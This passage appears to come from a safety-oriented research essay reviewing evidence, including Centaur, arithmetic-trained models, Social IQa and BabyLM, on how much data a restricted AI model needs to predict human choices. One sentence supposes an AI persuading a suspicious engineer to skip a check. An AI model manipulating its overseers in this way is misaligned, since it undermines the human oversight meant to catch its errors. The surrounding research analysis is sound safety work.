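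w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

An earlier study of people's gambles put the probability-weighting parameter γ at 0.61 for gains, which makes a 5% chance feel like about 13%. Without using any human choices, Zhu and colleagues reduced the model's internal numbers for different probabilities to a single scale and found that a γ of 0.58 fitted best, which turns 5% into about 14%. The match for losses was looser. People weigh losses about 2.25 times as heavily as gains, while the ratio calculated from the model's numbers was 1.4. Models trained on evenly spread numbers showed fewer of these human-like distortions.

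The model didn't need much arithmetic either. With 10,000 equations, or at most 260,000 tokens, it predicted human choices as well as it had with a million equations. Code and scientific papers contain far more arithmetic than that, though seldom in the form of gambles.

### How many human choices does the prediction need?

The regression could use up to about 11,700 of the 13,006 problems in the largest gambling dataset, which had 15,153 participants, but at most 243 of the 270 problems in a smaller one. With the smaller dataset, the arithmetic model still explained 51.7% of the variation in the remaining problems (with a margin of error of about five points), compared with 35.0% for Llama 3.

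At 50 tokens each, 243 gambles would take about 12,000 tokens, less than a tenth of a novel. If a restricted model could use them as well as the regression did, it could learn to predict people's choices in simple gambles from a single prompt. But each example would have to include the share of people who chose each option, a summary of many decisions that ordinary text rarely gives.

The researchers also turned each gamble into an equation before giving it to the model. A restricted model would have to do this part of the work itself. In ordinary life, someone has to work out what the options are and what each outcome means to the person choosing. A model that can compare $80 next month with $13 now may be unable to judge how much missing a sister's wedding would matter to someone.

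A model can also contain information that helps predict people and still predict them badly when asked. When the researchers described the gambles to Llama 3 in words and asked it to choose, its choices explained only 14% of the variation in the largest gambling dataset. A regression on its internal numbers explained 66%, although in this comparison the researchers fitted and tested the regression on the same problems.

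Zhu and colleagues suggest that the same method could extend to social choices and to how people update their beliefs, but they tested it only on choices involving risk and delay.

### Ten million choices

Centaur, the version of Llama 3.1 described earlier, covers a much wider range of behaviour. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata, Griffiths and colleagues fine-tuned it on 10,681,650 choices made by 60,092 people in experiments. The tasks included slot machines, memory tests and guessing the weather from cards. Written out in English, the data came to about 254 million tokens, the length of nearly 2,000 novels.

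Binz and colleagues kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. In predicting these participants' choices, Llama had an average loss of 0.58 before fine-tuning, and Centaur had 0.44. This means that Llama typically assigned a probability of about 56% to the option the person chose, and Centaur about 64%. Psychological models that were each designed for one kind of experiment had an average loss of 0.56.

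Before it was trained on any of these choices, Llama already predicted them almost as well as the specialised models did, presumably because it had been trained on such a wide range of text. Training on the ten million choices then improved its predictions modestly. The improvement may have been modest partly because people's choices are hard to predict exactly, so no model could have done much better.

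Centaur also did better than Llama on experiments it hadn't trained on. One replaced the familiar story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, and another tested logical reasoning, which the training data didn't cover at all. In a game where players predict someone else's decisions, Centaur was right 64% of the time about people but 35% about an artificial agent, and human players had shown a similar pattern. But most of the training data dealt with learning and decision-making, and the researchers hadn't yet added experiments from social psychology.

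### Was Centaur just repeating habits?

Critics argue that Centaur predicts choices without understanding the task. People in long experiments fall into habits, such as pressing the same key several times in a row. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu found that Centaur beat the specialised models even when they gave it no task. In other experiments, Centaur did worse than those models once Xie and Zhu removed the record of earlier choices.

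Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four experiments where it had done best. In one condition, they deleted everything except the keys people had pressed, and Centaur still beat the specialised models in two of the four experiments. In another, they replaced the original instructions with an instruction to always output J. Centaur did not follow it and still predicted human choices better than the specialised models in all four.

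The result with only the key presses is more convincing than the one with the strange instruction. Centaur was trained to predict what people do, so it may have ignored the instruction only because it had learned to do that well. The prompt also still included the text describing each round, and Centaur could work out much of the task from it. Liu and Ding found that Centaur did best with the full, correct text, so it was using some information besides people's habits.

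When Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Centaur's developers had not replied to its questions about this criticism. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took part in neither study, told Live Science that the broader programme is "not refuted" but that the burden of proof has shifted.

Later work gives Centaur some support. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents used Centaur in place of human volunteers in fifty experiments and developed theories from its choices. The study reports that such theories can also predict real people's behavior, which would be hard to explain if Centaur had learned only which key people tend to press next.

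Even if Centaur predicted people's choices perfectly, that would not show whether it reasons about minds. Pirolli (2025) argues in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur is heading towards a model of behaviour without cognition. This distinction matters only partly for safety, because a system could exploit a habit without understanding it. A shop that knows people rarely cancel subscriptions can profit from that without knowing why. But persuading a suspicious engineer to skip a check would probably take some idea of what the engineer suspects.

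A model may also need less data to learn one person's behaviour well than the size of Centaur's dataset suggests. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) recorded 261,551 decisions by 591 people, about 2.4% of the number of decisions used to train Centaur, and linked each person's behaviour across 12 tasks, including social ones. Their model could use a person's choices in one task to predict their choices in another, and it outperformed Centaur on people who were not in its training data. Part of that advantage may come from training on the same kinds of task as those in the test.

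None of this shows how many choices a code-trained model would need. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) fine-tuned smaller models on amounts ranging from a sixteenth of Centaur's data to all of it. That is the right kind of experiment, but the models had all learned from ordinary text beforehand, and even the smallest amount was about 16 million tokens.

### Social questions after ten examples

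In *UNICORN on RAINBOW*, Lourie, Le Bras and colleagues (2021) measured how quickly models learn to answer questions about social situations, using Social IQa (called SIQA in earlier sections). A question in this style might say that Anna forgot Ben's birthday and ask how Ben feels, with "hurt", "sleepy" and "proud" as the options. Random guessing gets about 33% of the questions right.

One experiment compared two copies of T5-Large, a Google model with 770 million parameters that had already trained on web text. The first copy trained only on Social IQa questions. The second first trained on five other sets of common-sense questions, about topics such as everyday stories and household objects.

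| Social IQa examples | Social IQa only | Five other sets first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.6% | 33.6% |
| 10 | 34.7% | 65.0% |
| 280 | 35.3% | 67.1% |
| 865 | 54.0% | 67.8% |
| 2,667 | 66.4% | 70.1% |
| 5,334 | 64.7% | 70.6% |
| 10,667 | 70.6% | 72.8% |

After ten examples, the copy with extra training was about as accurate as the other copy was after roughly 2,500. This advantage shrank as the number of examples grew. To reach 70.6%, the copy with extra training needed 5,334 examples, about half the 10,667 that the other copy needed.

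Lourie and colleagues plotted these matching numbers as a "cost equivalent curve". For any number of examples used by the ordinary model, the curve shows how many the better-prepared model needs to reach the same accuracy. It resembles effective data transferred, but it uses accuracy on a test about people instead of loss. Of the published measurements, it may be the closest to what developers of restricted models need.

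The jump between four and ten examples can't come from learning how people react, because six more questions cover very few social situations. The model must have known most of the answers already and needed the examples to learn how to give them. It also trained for much longer than "ten examples" suggests. The researchers updated the weights 50,000 times with 16 examples each, so the model went over each of the ten about 80,000 times. They also used the same questions to choose the best of several runs and to report its accuracy.

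Lourie and colleagues tried teaching social knowledge more directly with ATOMIC, a collection of statements such as that a person will be grateful if someone makes them coffee. Social IQa's questions were themselves based on ATOMIC. Yet with 280 Social IQa examples, a model that also trained on ATOMIC scored 34.5%, no better than guessing. With all the Social IQa examples, it scored 75.0%, compared with 73.8% without ATOMIC. Lourie and colleagues suspect that the format of the statements differed too much from that of the questions. A restricted model might therefore train on a lot of text about people and still fail a test of that knowledge until it has also trained on a few example questions.

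The same experiments allow a rough comparison between learning about people and learning about objects. PIQA consists of practical questions, such as how to find something lost in a carpet. After 865 examples and no extra training, the model had made about half of its eventual improvement over guessing on Social IQa, but only a third on PIQA. So the model, if anything, learned to answer the social questions faster. But the tests differ in format and difficulty, and the model had already learned about both subjects from web text.

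### A hundred novels, or a thousand

A restricted model would start with much less social knowledge than T5. BabyLM, a yearly challenge, is a closer comparison because researchers train models from scratch on about as much language as a child hears. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) gives its two main limits as 10 million and 100 million words, roughly 100 and 1,000 novels.

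These models can become good at grammar, but evidence of what they learn about people is scarcer. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Mueller and Ross, 2024) compares models on grammar, answering questions and understanding implied meaning, among other things. A model combining two common training methods did best out of 31 submissions. A model could do well overall by being good at grammar, so its rank is weak evidence of its social knowledge.

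EWoK (Elements of World Knowledge) would be more useful here because it has separate questions about social and physical situations. If a model's score on the social questions rose from near chance at 10 million words to well above it at 100 million, knowledge about people would be learnable from 100 million words. If only the score on the physical questions rose, knowledge about people would be harder to learn from that much text.

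Petty and colleagues' experiments with code and English, described earlier, give some reason to expect slow progress. After at least 13 billion tokens of English, about a hundred times BabyLM's larger limit, their models still scored close to chance at working out what an indirect answer meant. But a larger model might learn the task from less text.

### Passing by word patterns

A model can score well on a social test by using word patterns, without any reasoning about people. Liu and Ding mention reading tests in which "All above choices are correct" is often the right answer. A model fine-tuned on such a test learns to prefer that option even when it is wrong.

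Social IQa is open to a similar shortcut. Favours go with "grateful" and forgotten birthdays go with "hurt", so a model can often choose the right word by association. In HellaSwag, a computer wrote the wrong endings, and some may be easy to rule out because they sound odd. Both tests exclude questions that models found easy to guess, which reduces the problem but doesn't rule it out. Researchers can check for guessing by asking the question without the story. If the model still does well, it is getting the answer from the options.

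Pairs of questions are harder to pass in this way. In WinoGrande, one of the five other sets that Lourie and colleagues used, two questions often differ by a single word that reverses the answer. The story of Anna's keys can be paired similarly by adding a version in which she sees Ben move them.

But even pairs of stories can be too predictable. If every story uses the phrase "didn't see", a model can learn to name the first location whenever that phrase appears. A code-trained model might pick up this rule from a handful of examples. A stronger test would vary how Anna finds out, so that the model has to infer what she knows. For example, Ben might text her, or the shelf might be behind a glass door that she walks past.

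### How people choose and what they want

The best evidence that behaviour is compressible comes from choices with clearly stated options. Arithmetic accounts for much of how people gamble. The criticism of Centaur also supports this, since people's tendency to repeat their last choice is a very short rule that predicts a lot.

Binz and colleagues provide another example, using an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to explain the choices. It suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. The researchers turned this into a formula, but Centaur predicted the choices much better. They then looked at the choices that only Centaur got right and found that people had sided with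 a more reliable expert against the majority. When they changed the formula to weigh the number of positive ratings and the experts' reliability together, it fitted the data as well as Centaur did.

A short formula had therefore matched a model with 70 billion parameters, but only in a single experiment with fewer than 100 participants, and after the researchers had adjusted the formula to fit the same data. They also needed Centaur to find out what was missing, so even a short rule can take a lot of data to discover.

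The evidence that knowledge about people depends on many particulars comes mostly from tests about everyday life. A model scored worse on stories and everyday causes when researchers replaced most of its English training text with code. A model couldn't learn from a formula for choosing between gambles that someone who left a party early might have been bored. Llama's good initial performance on Centaur's experiments also suggests that training on varied text teaches regularities across many kinds of situation, while the arithmetic model covers only two.

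Both views could be right about different things. How people pursue a goal may be fairly simple, and a model trained on code or mathematics may already represent much of it. What people want, and what an event means to them, depends on far more detail. For example, a restricted model might learn from little text to predict how a candidate in a salary negotiation would weigh a bonus now against a larger one next year. It would probably need much more text to learn that she might refuse both if the offer came with a joke about her age.
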